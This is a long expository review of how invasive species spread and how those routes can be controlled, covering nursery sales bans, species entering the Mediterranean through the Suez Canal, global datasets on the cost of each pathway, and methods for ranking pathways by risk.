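These problems would be less serious if customers could see which nurseries followed the codes. But according to Hulme and colleagues, codes for the nursery trade had never included regular monitoring with published results. Florida's association did not collect information on what its members sold. Caton suggests certifying nurseries that comply or suspending members that don't. Either would require checking nurseries' stock, which would reduce the codes' cost advantage over regulation.

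### Do sales bans work better?

In the US, Beaury and colleagues found that 73% of unregulated invasive plant species were on sale, compared with 50% of those regulated by at least one state and 20% of those on the federal noxious weed list. Bans probably don't account for the whole gap, because some regulated plants are farm weeds that few gardeners would want, and governments sometimes leave popular plants unregulated.

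They also found that 93% of offers of regulated plants came from outside the states that regulated them, and took this as a sign that state rules work. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if only one state bans a plant, most offers will come from the other 47 even if every dealer ignores the ban. And 232 vendors were selling regulated plants in states that regulated them.

Shop inspections have found that many sellers don't comply with regulations. Wagner and Schreck report that 39.4% of nurseries and 39.4% of aquarium shops surveyed in Wisconsin were selling water plants that the state regulated. Hulme and colleagues cite an assessment of more than 1,000 US nurseries in which fewer than half complied with invasive-species rules. None of these figures compares sales before and after a ban, so they don't show how much a ban reduced sales.

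Unlike a voluntary code, a ban can be enforced. Wisconsin's enforcement escalates in steps that end in a citation and a fee, as Bartkowiak explains in *How Are We Attempting To Control Invasives In The Marketplace*. That gives a dealer a reason to comply even when competitors don't.

The pressures that weaken voluntary codes can also affect bans. Wisconsin regulates Japanese barberry, a popular shrub that can form dense thickets, but the list from the state's agriculture department (DATCP) exempts every cultivated variety that the rule does not name. Great Britain considered banning the sale of 15 plants and in 2013 announced a ban on five, all aquatic. The aquatic trade association had campaigned to keep the list short, and three species worth more than US$4 million a year in sales were left off.

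Several of the other plants were already so widespread that the trade questioned whether a ban would make any difference. Hulme and colleagues expected the British ban to have the most effect on the two rarest of the five species, floating pennywort and water primrose. For the other three, they thought it would need an eradication campaign alongside it. Even then, plants already in gardens and ponds would keep spreading, and some owners would keep dumping their waste illegally.

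## What does the Suez Canal show about corridors?

Most species that reach the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal swim or drift through by themselves. Nobody buys, sells or plants any of the species that arrive this way, so codes of conduct and sales bans cannot keep them out. Cucinelli, Doria and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping Gaps in Current Knowledge on the Biology and Ecology* that more than 1,000 alien species have been introduced to the Mediterranean. More than 600 are Lessepsian, meaning they came through the canal from the Red Sea or the wider Indo-Pacific. The term comes from Ferdinand de Lesseps, whose company dug the canal.

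### How the canal became a route

The canal opened in 1869 as a sea-level channel about 160 km long and 8 m deep. The commission that planned it in the 1850s first favoured a lock at each end, but the engineer Luigi Negrelli persuaded it to leave them out. Animals and larvae could therefore move between the Red Sea and the Mediterranean without passing through a lock.

Two salinity barriers probably slowed the invasion of the Mediterranean by Red Sea species. The canal runs through the Bitter Lakes, a natural salt basin about 50 km north of Suez, and for decades the lakes were too salty for many marine organisms to cross. At the northern end, fresh water from the Nile flowed into the Mediterranean and deterred animals used to the salty Red Sea. Nature Asia (2015) overstates the effect of these barriers in reporting that they kept Red Sea species out for about 80 years. The marbled rabbitfish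 had reached the coast of Palestine by 1924, and other species had come through before 1910.

Both barriers later weakened. The salt in the lakes gradually dissolved, and Egyptian farms and cities diluted the water further by discharging wastewater into it. *Enlargement of the Suez Canal*, by the conservation group Bloom Association, dates the loss of the salt barrier to the widening of the canal in the 1960s. The Aswan High Dam, which blocked the Nile in 1965, then held back much of the river's fresh water. The dam also held back nutrients, as *Molecular Evidence for Lessepsian Invasion of Soritids (Larger Symbiont Bearing Benthic Foraminifera)* points out, and the resulting very nutrient-poor water suits many tropical species.

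Meanwhile Egypt kept enlarging the canal to take bigger ships. The channel's cross-section grew from 304 square metres in 1869 to 1,800 in the 1960s and 5,200 in 2010, about 17 times the original. After Egypt opened the "New Suez Canal" in August 2015, the waterway had two parallel channels along 113 km of its length. The sea at the canal's northern end was also warming. The surface off the Levant, the Mediterranean's eastern coast, warmed by about 0.04°C a year between 1982 and 2019, or about 1.5°C in all.

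These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. This matters for restoring the salt barrier, because the original barrier worked alongside the Nile's flood, when the canal was much smaller and the Mediterranean was cooler.

### How many species have come through?

Published totals vary considerably. The World Economic Forum's *How to stop the Mediterranean’s invasive species* (2014) gave more than 350 species, and *A dangerous swim for the Mediterranean* (2015), by the campaign group Oceana, gave 443. *Parasites of pufferfish, Lagocephalus spp. and Torquigener flavimaculosus of the Israeli Mediterranean* reports 400 to 500 confirmed Red Sea species by 2020. The most recent figure, from Cucinelli and colleagues, is more than 600.

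The best recent totals for alien species in the Mediterranean, from all routes, are close to 1,000. *Validated Inventories of Non-Indigenous Species (NIS) for the Mediterranean Sea* (Galanidi, Aissi and colleagues, 2023) lists 1,006 up to December 2020. *Established non-indigenous species increased by 40% in 11 years* (Zenetos, Albano and colleagues, 2022) lists 993 up to December 2021, of which 751 were established and 242 were casual, usually known from only one or two finds. Lessepsian species therefore make up somewhere between 40% and 60% of the total.

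The share of alien species that arrived through the canal varies between countries. It is nearly all of those off Israel and over 60% of those in Tunisian waters, according to the 2025 global assessment *Biological invasions*. The figure of over 40% that Hulme and colleagues quote for Europe's seas as a whole covers all canals and comes from *Invading European seas* (2013), by Katsanevakis, Zenetos and colleagues. *A Global Account of Established Non‐Native Fish Species* (Haubrock, Novello and colleagues, 2025) found that corridors are also the main pathway for established alien marine fish worldwide.

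New arrivals explain part of the difference between the Lessepsian totals, and differing definitions probably explain much of the rest. *Clinical Marine Toxicology* uses "Lessepsian" both for animals that swam through the canal and for those that ships carried through it, which the CBD scheme would class as stowaways. Galanidi and colleagues divide a species equally among its possible pathways, so a mussel that may have used either the canal or a ship's hull adds half a species to each pathway's total.

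Authors also differ in the evidence they accept. Zenetos and colleagues include some molluscs that nobody has yet matched to a named species, if the pictures are clear enough to recognise them again. They usually exclude molluscs known only from empty shells found before 2010, because such shells may be tourists' souvenirs. The effect of such rules is clearest in Turkey. *Current status (as of end of 2020) of marine alien species*, by Çinar, Bilecenoğlu and colleagues (2021), lists 539 alien species, while Galanidi and colleagues list 437 for the same date. Galanidi and colleagues count only species on Turkey's Aegean and Levantine coasts. They were also cautious about Foraminifera, single-celled organisms with shells, because national experts disagreed sharply about which are alien. Çinar and colleagues include 91 Foraminifera.

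Researchers reported 352 new alien species in the Mediterranean between 2011 and 2021, counting all routes of arrival, or about 32 a year. They reported 79 in 2020 and 2021, or about 40 a year. But Galanidi and colleagues found signs of a slowdown after 2010, though they warn that late reporting could explain it. Both trends depend on how hard people look. For example, recent mollusc surveys off Israel added about 30 species to the Mediterranean list.

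### What the new species do

Few biologists have measured what Lessepsian species do to native ones. The best figures are for two species of rabbitfish, which eat seaweed. Marine biologists surveyed about 1,000 km of Greek and Turkish coast and found that where rabbitfish were abundant, canopy-forming seaweeds were 65% less abundant, the total mass of life on the seabed was 60% lower, and the number of species was 40% lower. The survey compared places rather than following one place over time, so warmer water may account for some of the difference. However, rabbitfish are known to strip rocks of the seaweeds they prefer.

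The silver-cheeked toadfish, an extremely poisonous pufferfish, was first recorded in the Mediterranean in 2003, off Turkey. Cucinelli and colleagues divided the sea into 10 km by 10 km squares and found records of it in 434 of them by 2025. It spread to about 28 new squares a year until about 2020 and about six a year since, so it may have reached most of the places that suit it. The lionfish, which has venomous spines and eats small native fish, was first recorded in the Mediterranean in 1991, off Israel. It is still spreading quickly, and has reached about 57 new squares a year since about 2014.

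The nomad jellyfish has formed large swarms off the Levant each summer since the early 1980s. Its painful stings can last for weeks, so bathers stay out of the water. The swarms also block the cooling-water intakes of power stations and fill fishing nets, and crews sometimes throw away an entire haul. At least five of the 18 species of true jellyfish recorded in the Mediterranean came through the canal, according to *The Westernmost Record of the Scyphomedusa Cassiopea andromeda*.

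Egyptian officials think that scientists exaggerate the harm. Moustafa Fouda, an adviser to Egypt's environment minister, estimated that less than 5% of the invaders were "disruptive" and argued that others replace overfished species and bring economic benefits (*Mediterranean Sea ecology altered by invasive species*, Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, January 2020). Çinar and colleagues give a higher figure for Turkey, classifying 105 alien species, 19% of the total, as invasive in at least one region. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Turkish one includes species that arrived by other routes and "invasive" is probably a broader term than "disruptive".

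Fouda is right that some of the species are useful. The Israeli marine biologist Bella Galil, one of the canal's leading critics, says half the fish Israelis now eat are invasive species. But the people who sell these fish are often not the people who bear the damage from other species, such as jellyfish that get into a power station's pipes.

### Did they swim, or come by ship?

Egyptian experts quoted by the Associated Press attribute the invasions to warming seas and ballast water rather than the canal's expansion. Warming can explain why a tropical fish survives off Lebanon, but not how it got there. Ballast water is a more serious alternative because thousands of ships pass through the canal each year. A mussel found at the canal's northern end could have crossed on a hull or in a ballast tank, and it would count as a corridor introduction only if it had drifted through as a larva.

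*Clinical Marine Toxicology* uses mobility to separate corridor species, which swim through the canal, from stowaways, which travel attached to ships. This works well for adult fish but less well for mussels and barnacles, because their larvae drift freely before they settle.

Dates and places of discovery are more useful. A species found first in the canal, then off Israel and Lebanon, and only later in Greece and Italy has probably come through the canal by itself. One found first in a distant port has more likely come by ship. But this inference depends on complete records. *Exploring the Enigmatic Spread and Spatial Dynamics of Bursatella leachii* describes how researchers dated the first record of this sea hare, a large sea slug, in the canal to 1967. A naturalist had found it in abundance in one of the canal's lakes in 1933–34 but reported it under another name, so later researchers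 often missed the record.

Genetic evidence can show how many animals founded a population. A few aquarium fish probably started the lionfish invasion of the western Atlantic, and the lionfish there have little genetic diversity. *Invasion genomics of lionfish in the Mediterranean Sea* reports that the Mediterranean population is as diverse as its source population, and attributes the contrast with the Atlantic to the different modes of invasion. The Mediterranean result is consistent with many fish continuing to arrive through the canal, but repeated discharges of ballast water from ships could also bring in many founders.

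Matching an organism's genes to a Red Sea population establishes where it came from but not how it travelled. Sometimes even the origin is in doubt. Biologists have long treated the mussel *Brachidontes pharaonis* as a textbook Lessepsian species. In the early 1970s, a small native mussel was 250 times more common than *B. pharaonis* on Israeli shores. Now *B. pharaonis* covers the same rocks and the native mussel is scarce. But a genetic study in 2021 suggested that *B. pharaonis* might itself be native to the Mediterranean. Zenetos and colleagues find this very implausible, because collectors had studied the area's shells for so long that they were unlikely to have missed it. They also note that the study sampled too few places to trace the populations' origins.

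Most species lack this much evidence. Galanidi and colleagues assigned each one its most likely pathway from the published literature, or from expert judgement where the literature didn't identify one. Their corridor total is therefore an informed estimate, more reliable for fish than for small attached animals. The uncertainty matters for control because a barrier in the canal would not stop larvae inside a ship's ballast tank.

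### Did the 2015 enlargement bring more species?

Galil and other marine biologists warned that a larger canal would let in more species, and the Associated Press reported in 2020 that the influx had increased significantly since 2015. The Suez Canal Authority replied that the flow of water into the Mediterranean had risen by only 4%, with "little impact on water flow and plankton movement".

A rise in new records after 2015 would not prove that more species were arriving, because molluscs can live in the Mediterranean for decades before anyone notices them. The same problem occurs with fish. A bluespotted cornetfish was caught off Lebanon in 1975, more than 25 years before the species began to spread rapidly. *Numerous new records of tropical non-indigenous species in the Eastern Mediterranean* therefore distinguishes the rate of discovery, which has risen, from the rate of arrival. Lessepsian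 fish arrived at a constant rate from about 1930 to 2010, according to an estimate that corrects for changes in sampling effort. Egypt widened and deepened the canal several times in those years, so enlarging it did not clearly increase the rate at which fish arrived.

Cucinelli and colleagues' data are also evidence against attributing all later changes to the 2015 works. They fitted lines to the spread of each fish and estimated when it sped up. For the lionfish and both rabbitfish, the last acceleration came in 2013 or 2014, and even the upper limits of the estimates fall before the new channel opened in August 2015. But these fish were already in the Mediterranean, so their spread is weak evidence of how many new species have entered since. The estimate of constant arrivals ends in 2010, and the effect of the latest enlargement remains uncertain.

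### Who is responsible?

The 2008 pathway scheme makes the developer responsible for a corridor. De Lesseps's company dug the Suez Canal, but Egypt nationalised the company in 1956 and took over its assets and obligations. Egypt also chose to enlarge the canal later, so it cannot easily treat the canal's effects as inherited. European countries have some responsibility too, though less directly, because most ships using the canal are travelling to or from European ports.

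Egypt is a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires states to take all necessary measures to prevent accidental introductions that could significantly harm the marine environment. It is also a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity. In *The enlargement of the Suez Canal and introduction of non-indigenous species*, Galil, Boero and colleagues (2015) argued that the Convention on Biological Diversity obliged Egypt to consider effects across borders, and called for a transparent environmental impact assessment of the enlargement.

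It is unclear how well Egypt assessed the project. In the 2014 World Economic Forum article, marine biologists noted that public information about the works did not mention an assessment. After the opening, Oceana said that nobody had carried one out. According to Deccan Herald's *A rising flood of invasive species*, Egypt had promised the European Union the information by May, but EU officials were still waiting for a definitive report. The Associated Press later named Tarek Temraz, a marine biologist at Suez Canal University, as the author of the environment ministry's assessment, so Oceana's claim may be wrong. Even so, neighbouring countries could not read the assessment before the opening, so it gave them no chance to ask for a barrier.

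Egypt has also resisted official statements about the cause. At UN Environment Programme talks, Egyptian delegates reportedly refused to sign an updated action plan for the Mediterranean unless it omitted the statement that invasive species were coming through the canal. A treaty that relies on states to manage their own pathways has little effect if the canal's operator does not accept that the canal is one.

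### Could salt close the route again?

Galil has proposed using brine, the very salty waste water from desalination plants, to make the Bitter Lakes a barrier again. Other researchers have suggested the same, including Gustavo Castellanos-Galindo and his co-authors in a 2020 study that Nature Asia reported. One advantage is that desalination plants already produce brine and have to dispose of it. In 2021 Egypt invited bids for 17 new plants with a combined capacity of 2.8 million cubic metres a day, though only plants near the canal could supply the brine.

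The Canal Authority has already made the lakes slightly saltier by diverting farm wastewater away from them. It reported a 3% rise by 2020, which Galil called inadequate. If the lakes were about as salty as the Red Sea, at roughly 40 parts per thousand, a 3% rise would add only a little over one part per thousand. Designing a proper barrier would require finding out how salty the water must be to stop most species, and whether that much salt would kill the lakes' own animals and damage their fisheries. Salt-tolerant species would still get through, as some did past the original barrier.

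Locks would physically obstruct animals moving through the canal. Galil has suggested gated sections of very salty water at both ends, according to a news report reposted by York University. Speakers at a workshop covered by gCaptain also discussed creating a strong current against the animals' direction of travel.

The Suez Canal is usually compared with the Panama Canal, where ships climb through locks to Gatun Lake, which is fresh water, and descend through more locks to the other ocean. A sea fish has to pass the locks and survive the lake, and the Bloom Association says few invasive species have done so in over a hundred years. But Panama opened larger locks in 2016, so the earlier record may understate the current risk.

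The only cost figure in this debate also comes from Panama. Deccan Herald's report argues that because the land at Suez is flat, locks there should cost less than the US$3.2 billion that Panama expected to pay for modern ones. This comparison is not an engineering estimate, and it leaves out the cost of delays. The Bloom Association points out that locks have never harmed Panama's business, but ships cannot cross Panama without them. At Suez, every ship would have to wait for gates it does not need. A surcharge on canal tolls could pay for construction, though shipowners would probably object to paying more for a slower passage.

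A barrier in the canal would not remove the species already in the Mediterranean. The longer a Lessepsian species has been there, the further west it has generally spread. The recent arrivals off Israel and Lebanon will probably spread west too, and boats may help them. Galanidi and colleagues found that most of the alien species now living in all four parts of the Mediterranean travel by shipping and recreational boating. Harbours and marinas would therefore still need controls on hull fouling even if Egypt closed the canal to wildlife.

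## Which pathways bring the most species and the most damage?

Escape brings in the most alien species worldwide, but species that arrive accidentally, as contaminants or stowaways, have cost far more money. Corridors account for less than 7% of the introductions with a known pathway in a dataset covering 101 countries, whereas roughly half of the alien species in the Mediterranean came through the Suez Canal. The pathway is unknown for about a third of the introductions in that dataset, which makes these rankings less certain.

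### Different organisms, different routes

Saul, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing patterns in introduction pathways of alien species*, combined the global and European databases on which the drafters of the CBD scheme had tested it. The combined data cover 8,323 species. Of the 3,950 plants, 3,242 (82%) had escaped. Escape and release were the most important pathways for vertebrates, while most invertebrates, algae, fungi and microorganisms arrived unintentionally. Hulme and his co-authors described a broadly similar pattern in 2008, although they associated vertebrates mainly with release.

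Saul and colleagues could not reliably tell contaminants from stowaways for 927 of the European species, so they merged the two categories. In the European reclassification project, which kept them separate, most microorganisms were contaminants and most aquatic invertebrates were stowaways. Among insects with known economic costs, 74 species arrived mainly as contaminants and 43 mainly as stowaways.

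Fish are an exception among aquatic animals because people move so many of them on purpose. Haubrock and colleagues list 1,535 established alien fish species worldwide. They record 379 species under escape, 136 under corridor, 107 under release, and only 14 under contaminant and stowaway together. Freshwater fish mostly escaped from fish farms or the aquarium trade, while marine fish mostly came through canals. Of the releases, 84 were for fishing. For example, anglers took the European catfish to southern Europe, where this large predator has eliminated native fish from some waters.

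Haubrock and colleagues took much of their pathway information from Saul and colleagues' dataset, so these fish figures do not independently confirm the earlier study. The four totals add up to 636, so at least 59% of the established species have no recorded pathway.

Saul and colleagues used two databases that share 460 species, and this overlap gives some idea of how reliable such records are. For each pathway, they calculated how often the databases agreed, meaning that both listed the pathway or neither did. Agreement was above 80% for most pathways in plants, vertebrates and invertebrates.

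This measure makes the records of rare pathways look more reliable than they are. Suppose two databases cover the same 200 species, and each lists five that arrived by canal, with no species on both lists. Their score is still 95%, because they agree that the other 190 species did not arrive by canal.

Agreement was lower for release and escape, with the databases differing on at least one of the two for 31% of the shared plants and 24% of the shared vertebrates. Some of these differences may be real, since one database is global and the other European, and a bird that people released in Australia may have escaped from cages in Spain. But some are probably errors or differences of interpretation, so a small lead of either pathway over the other means little.

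### Introductions by country

McGrannachan, Pagad and McGeoch (2021), in *A multiregional assessment of transnational pathways of introduction*, counted introduction events instead of species. An event is the first recorded introduction of a species to a country outside its native range. They found 18,746 dated events involving 4,832 species.

| Category | Introduction events | Share of events with a known pathway |
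|---|---|---|
| Escape | 7,094 | 56% |
| Contaminant | 1,982 | 16% |
| Stowaway | 1,581 | 12% |
| Release | 1,078 | 8% |
| Corridor | 828 | 7% |
| Unaided | 148 | 1% |
| Unknown | 6,035 | – |

Horticulture accounts for 3,581 events, about half of all escapes. Agriculture and aquaculture add roughly a thousand each. About four in five stowaways came by ship, in ballast water, on the hull or elsewhere on the vessel.

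This method gives more weight to widespread species, because a weed that has reached 40 countries counts 40 times. But a hundred shipments of the same beetle to the same country count as one event, so the table does not measure propagule pressure.

Requiring a date also excluded most of the available records. McGrannachan and colleagues estimate about 98,000 introduction events in all, of which their sample covers roughly a fifth. The sample leaves out 5,113 species with known pathways because no reliable source dated their introduction. Dates are probably easier to find for deliberate imports than for accidental arrivals, so the table probably overstates the share of escapes and releases.

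### Have accidental introductions overtaken deliberate ones?

Among introductions with a known pathway, the data from McGrannachan and colleagues include 8,172 intentional and 4,539 unintentional events, with escapes counted as intentional. They also count all 6,035 events with an unknown pathway as unintentional, which raises that total to 10,574. They conclude that unintentional introductions have outnumbered intentional ones since the early twentieth century.

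Accidental arrivals leave fewer records, so most of the unknown events may well have been accidental. But accidental introductions would be the majority overall only if they made up at least 80% of the unknown events. That is possible, but the data do not establish it.

The trends within the known pathways are more informative. McGrannachan and colleagues fitted a growth curve to each category from 1800 onwards. Recorded introductions rose significantly in all six, but stowaways rose about twice as steeply as escapes, and corridors about three times as steeply. Corridors started from almost nothing, which makes fast growth easier. The data show strong growth in movement by ship and canal, but not a general shift from deliberate to accidental routes, because contaminants grew no faster than escapes.

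In *Changes in pathways and vectors of biological invasions in Northwest Europe* (2017), Zieritz, Gallardo and colleagues examined 359 alien species in Great Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands. McGrannachan and colleagues cite the study as further evidence that stowaways, particularly marine ones, are becoming more important.

Deliberate releases have not clearly declined. Over the whole period, recorded releases grew about as steeply as escapes. The only subcategory without significant growth was "release in nature for use", which had only 229 events.

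Intentional introductions as a whole may have fallen more recently. The cumulative totals imply 853 new intentional events between 1981 and 1990, 797 in the next decade and 680 in the following one. Over the same three decades, unintentional and unknown events together rose from 749 to 1,342 and then fell to 1,166. Stricter import rules could explain the fall in intentional introductions, but so could delays in discovering and reporting species, because the researchers collected their data in 2016 and 2017. About half of the increase in the unintentional total since 1970 consists of events with an unknown pathway, so the apparent shift towards accidental introductions is harder to interpret.

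### What has happened since?

The 2021 dataset ends in 2017, the year the Ballast Water Management Convention took effect, so it cannot show whether the convention has reduced the number of stowaways.

More recent data on fish show that the number of alien fish recorded for the first time each year has been falling for decades, contrary to projections that introductions of alien species will keep rising until 2050. Haubrock and colleagues, who report the decline, suggest that introductions may really have slowed, partly because of rules such as the European Union's 2007 regulation on alien species in aquaculture. Reporting delays are another possible explanation, although they explain a dip in the last few years better than a decline lasting decades.

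There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Only 53% of the records have a date, and the figure is just 35% in North America, which has the most alien fish. Haubrock and colleagues give the trend by continent, not by pathway, so a fall could mean that people are releasing fewer fish for angling, that fish farms have become more secure, or that the most popular species have already reached most of the places where people want them.

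Trends in fish introductions are also a poor guide to trends in other organisms. Fish farmers and aquarium dealers know which species they import, so a regulator can restrict those species directly. Fish introductions can therefore decline while the number of insects arriving in packaging or larvae on ships' hulls keeps growing.

### Which pathways cost the most?

In a count of species, a harmless garden plant counts as much as a beetle that kills forests. In *Introduction pathways of economically costly invasive alien species*, Turbelin, Diagne and colleagues (2022) compared pathways by economic cost instead, using InvaCost, a global database of invasion costs.

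The analysis included only costs actually incurred between 1970 and 2020, taken from reliable or reproducible estimates and attributed to a single species. These criteria left 606 species, of which 478 had a known pathway. Each species was assigned to its most important pathway, or to several if the sources did not show which was most important. The analysis spread multi-year costs over the years concerned and converted all costs to 2017 US dollars.

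| Category | Species | Total cost, 1970–2020 | Average annual cost per species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowaway | 113 | US$144.9 billion | US$89.4 million |
| Contaminant | 159 | US$99.3 billion | US$158.0 million |
| Escape | 243 | about US$46 billion | US$25.4 million |
| Release | 121 | about US$21 billion | US$16.4 million |
| Unaided | few | US$2.2 billion | US$25.0 million |
| Corridor | few | US$0.04 billion | US$0.5 million |

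The totals for escape and release are estimates from the shares Turbelin and colleagues give for plants and mammals. Their abstract has higher totals, US$87.4 billion for escape and US$64.2 billion for release, but these exceed the maximums in the paper's sensitivity test. Stowaways and contaminants cost more than escape and release with either set of figures.

Stowaways have the highest total cost, while contaminants have the highest average annual cost per species. The averages for both categories depend heavily on a few very costly species. Insects account for about 80% of the total cost in each category, and many of the costliest insects damage crops, forests or human health.

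The high cost of accidental arrivals is therefore probably due in large part to insects, which are expensive and usually arrive by accident. But accidental arrivals also cost more within other groups. Plants that arrived as contaminants cost US$22 billion, compared with US$17 billion for plants that escaped, although far more plants arrive on purpose. Mammals that arrived as stowaways, notably rats, cost US$24 billion, while escaped mammals cost US$16 billion and released ones US$13 billion.

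Turbelin and colleagues suggest that accidental arrivals may spread for longer before anyone notices them and that deliberate introductions should be easier to monitor, but they present both as ideas that need more research. Public attitudes may also affect management costs. When the authorities in Britain and Italy proposed to control grey squirrels, the public objected strongly. If protests prevent control, a popular species will have low management costs however much harm it does.

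Unintentional introductions had significantly higher annual costs per species than deliberate ones, both for management and for estimates that combined management with damage. For damage alone, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.066). Some of the apparent gap may therefore reflect how much governments choose to spend on management.

### Would a different classification change the ranking?

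Stowaways have cost more than contaminants, but their lead depends partly on how analysts classify wood packaging. Species that arrived in packing material cost US$83 billion, more than those from any other subcategory, and the CBD scheme counts them as stowaways. If they were all counted as contaminants instead, the stowaway total could fall to about US$62 billion, well below the contaminant total. Accidental introductions would still cost more than deliberate ones.

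The 128 species with unknown pathways make less difference. Turbelin and colleagues assigned each of them a pathway at random, weighted by the pathways of similar organisms, and repeated this 200 times. Stowaways and contaminants remained the costliest. This is reassuring as long as the species with unknown pathways resemble the others in their group.

Turbelin and colleagues also argue that uneven recording cannot explain the high cost of stowaways, because stowaways have some of the fewest cost records. This shows that stowaways don't look expensive only because people have studied them more, but another bias is still possible. Economists may study an accidental arrival only after it has become a serious pest, which would also produce the database's small number of very expensive species.

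The estimate for damage from corridors, US$40 million worldwide over 50 years, is almost certainly too low. Jellyfish from the Red Sea alone disrupt fishing and power stations in the eastern Mediterranean. Turbelin and colleagues usually treated corridors and unaided spread as less important pathways, so most species that used them are counted under another pathway or do not appear.

The categories also do not show how closely some deliberate and accidental introductions are connected. Turbelin and colleagues found that the other trades accidental arrivals most often depended on were agriculture, horticulture and the ornamental trade. The live plant trade therefore appears twice in these data, through plants that escape and through the insects and diseases that travel with traded plants. Counting only the cost of escaped plants would underestimate the harm done by the trade.

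### Is ecological damage greatest on the same routes?

The limited evidence on ecological damage suggests a different pattern. In a 2017 study of Europe, Pergl and others found that plants that arrived by release, through corridors or unaided were more likely to have an ecological impact than those that arrived as contaminants. McGrannachan and colleagues cite the same study as finding that impacts are more often associated with intentional introductions than with unintentional ones.

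This is compatible with the cost data, because ecological harm and financial cost don't always occur together. A shrub that crowds out native plants on sand dunes may cause serious ecological harm without costing anyone money, and a beetle that destroys a crop has a measurable cost even if it never leaves the fields. The finding about unaided spread may be partly circular, because a plant has to be good at establishing and spreading before it can cross a border by itself.

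Harmful species also tend to have more pathways. Saul and colleagues compared 157 species from the European Environment Agency's list of the worst invaders with the other species in the European database. The listed species had more pathways on average, and more of them had arrived both intentionally and unintentionally. Repeated arrivals by different routes could make a species more likely to succeed, but biologists also study harmful species more closely, so they are more likely to discover a second or third pathway. Turbelin and colleagues, however, found no relationship between the number of pathways and economic cost.

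For most species, nobody has recorded any impact. A global register of invasive species lists impacts for 80 of the established alien fish species. Haubrock and colleagues searched the literature and other databases and found impacts for 446, still only 29% of the total. A pathway may therefore look harmless because nobody has studied the species that use it.

### What the counts leave out

Small organisms are badly under-represented in the data. Fungi and a group of mostly microorganisms make up only 2% of the species in Saul and colleagues' combined dataset. The few fungi with known costs are among the most expensive species per year, both as stowaways and as contaminants, so the true cost of these pathways could be considerably higher than recorded. Marine invertebrates, which arrive mainly by ship, are also easy to miss.

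Unaided spread is missing from most of the data. Saul and colleagues left it out because one of their databases did not yet include it. McGrannachan and colleagues found only 148 cases of it, even though they counted each country separately and many of the 101 countries share land borders.

Any method of counting species with several pathways has drawbacks. Turbelin and colleagues assigned some species to more than one category, so their four largest categories contain 636 entries for fewer than 478 different species. The full cost of a species can therefore appear in two totals, so the totals cannot be added. McGrannachan and colleagues used one category per event, which avoids double counting but omits any other route the species took.

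The choice of database can also determine which pathway ranks first. Vertebrates made up 69% of the species in the global database that Saul and colleagues used, but only 6% in the European one, where 57% were plants. Because plants mostly escape, a database full of plants will show escape as the leading pathway even if more insects than plants are arriving. The European database also supplied about three-quarters of the species in the combined dataset, so the combined "global" pattern is largely European. The fish data are similarly biased towards the United States, which has 719 of the 1,535 established species on record.

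Saul and colleagues recommend the combined data for setting global priorities and the separate databases for regional questions. The cost data support this advice, because the costliest category differs by region. Contaminants were the costliest in Africa, Europe and Oceania, while stowaways were the costliest in Asia and in North and Central America. Releases were the costliest in the Antarctic region, mainly because governments have spent money managing mammals introduced there deliberately. These comparisons are rough, because Turbelin and colleagues converted costs at market exchange rates, which ignore price differences between countries. But they are a good reason for a government to check its own records before adopting a global ranking.

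## How are pathways ranked by risk?

Analysts rank pathways by counting past introductions, measuring current traffic, weighting introductions by their impact, or estimating expected harm. The method can change which pathway ranks first. Among alien plants in the Czech Republic, for example, a released species was more than twice as likely to become invasive as an escaped one, but escapes produced more than twice as many invasive species in total.

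### Four methods

| Ranking by | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past introductions | Pathway records for species already present | Reflects old trade and uneven recording |
| Current traffic | Trade, shipping and travel statistics | Leaves out what the goods and ships carry |
| Introductions weighted by impact | Pathway records and an impact score for each species | Few species have a measured impact |
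| Expected harm | Arrivals, two probabilities and damage for each species | The data rarely exist |

The easiest way to rank pathways is by their number of past introductions, because this requires only a database of alien species. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) suggested this criterion in its 2014 note on pathways, but cautioned that corridors might rank low only because the databases contained too few marine species. It expected later analyses to include the severity of invasions as well as their number.

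Traffic figures are more current, since a port can count ships years before anyone finds the species they brought. Essl and colleagues cite a study in which adding such proxies for arrivals to a model of suitable habitat made its predictions 20% more accurate. But two cargoes of the same size can carry very different risks. Maize from the United States brought the western corn rootworm, a beetle, to Europe, while maize from Argentina does not carry it because the beetle is not established there. Risk also depends on how similar the climates are at origin and destination. In 2005, half of world trade by volume was between countries with similar rainfall and average temperatures less than 5°C apart, so many stowaways and contaminants arrive somewhere they can survive.

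Weighting by impact accounts for pathways that bring in few species but cause a lot of damage. In North America, more species of tree-feeding insect have arrived on live plants than in wood and wood packaging. But the wood-boring insects that arrived in wood have done more harm to trees, so a simple species count would rank the two pathways in the wrong order.

The most demanding method estimates the harm a pathway is likely to cause:

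expected harm = arrivals × chance of establishing × chance of becoming invasive once established × damage

An analyst calculates this for each species on the pathway and adds up the results. When the same species arrives many times, they must replace the first two terms with the chance that at least one arrival succeeds, because a species can become newly established in a region only once.

Essl and colleagues list ten variables that a quantitative assessment would ideally include. Some, such as the volume and frequency of imports, survival in transit, and how well inspection and fumigation work, determine how many organisms arrive alive. Others, such as the climate, the season, and how easily an organism can get from the goods into a suitable habitat, affect establishment. Researchers know these values for very few species, and only for quite specific pathways. The list doesn't include damage,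 which an analyst has to estimate separately.

### A worked example: Czech plants

Pyšek, Jarošík and Pergl (2011), in *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success*, provide enough data to calculate most of the formula for the Czech Republic. They classified 1,007 plant species introduced there after 1500 according to pathway and how far each invasion had progressed. They left out corridors, which they considered irrelevant for plants, and unaided spread, for which they had too little data. They counted species with several pathways under each one.

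| Pathway | Species introduced | Established | Invasive | Share that became invasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 93 | 42 | 19 | 20.4% |
| Escape | 599 | 155 | 46 | 7.7% |
| Contaminant | 443 | 76 | 23 | 5.2% |
| Stowaway | 254 | 50 | 13 | 5.1% |

The "established" column includes the invasive species. The first three terms of the formula give 19 invasive species for releases (93 × 45.2% × 45.2%) and 46 for escapes (599 × 25.9% × 29.7%). Escape therefore ranks first in total, although release ranks first per species.

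The two rankings are useful for different decisions. An authority considering an application to plant a new shrub in the countryside needs the rate per species, which is a reason to be strict about releases. A ministry dividing its budget between pathways needs the totals, which are a reason to spend on garden plants.

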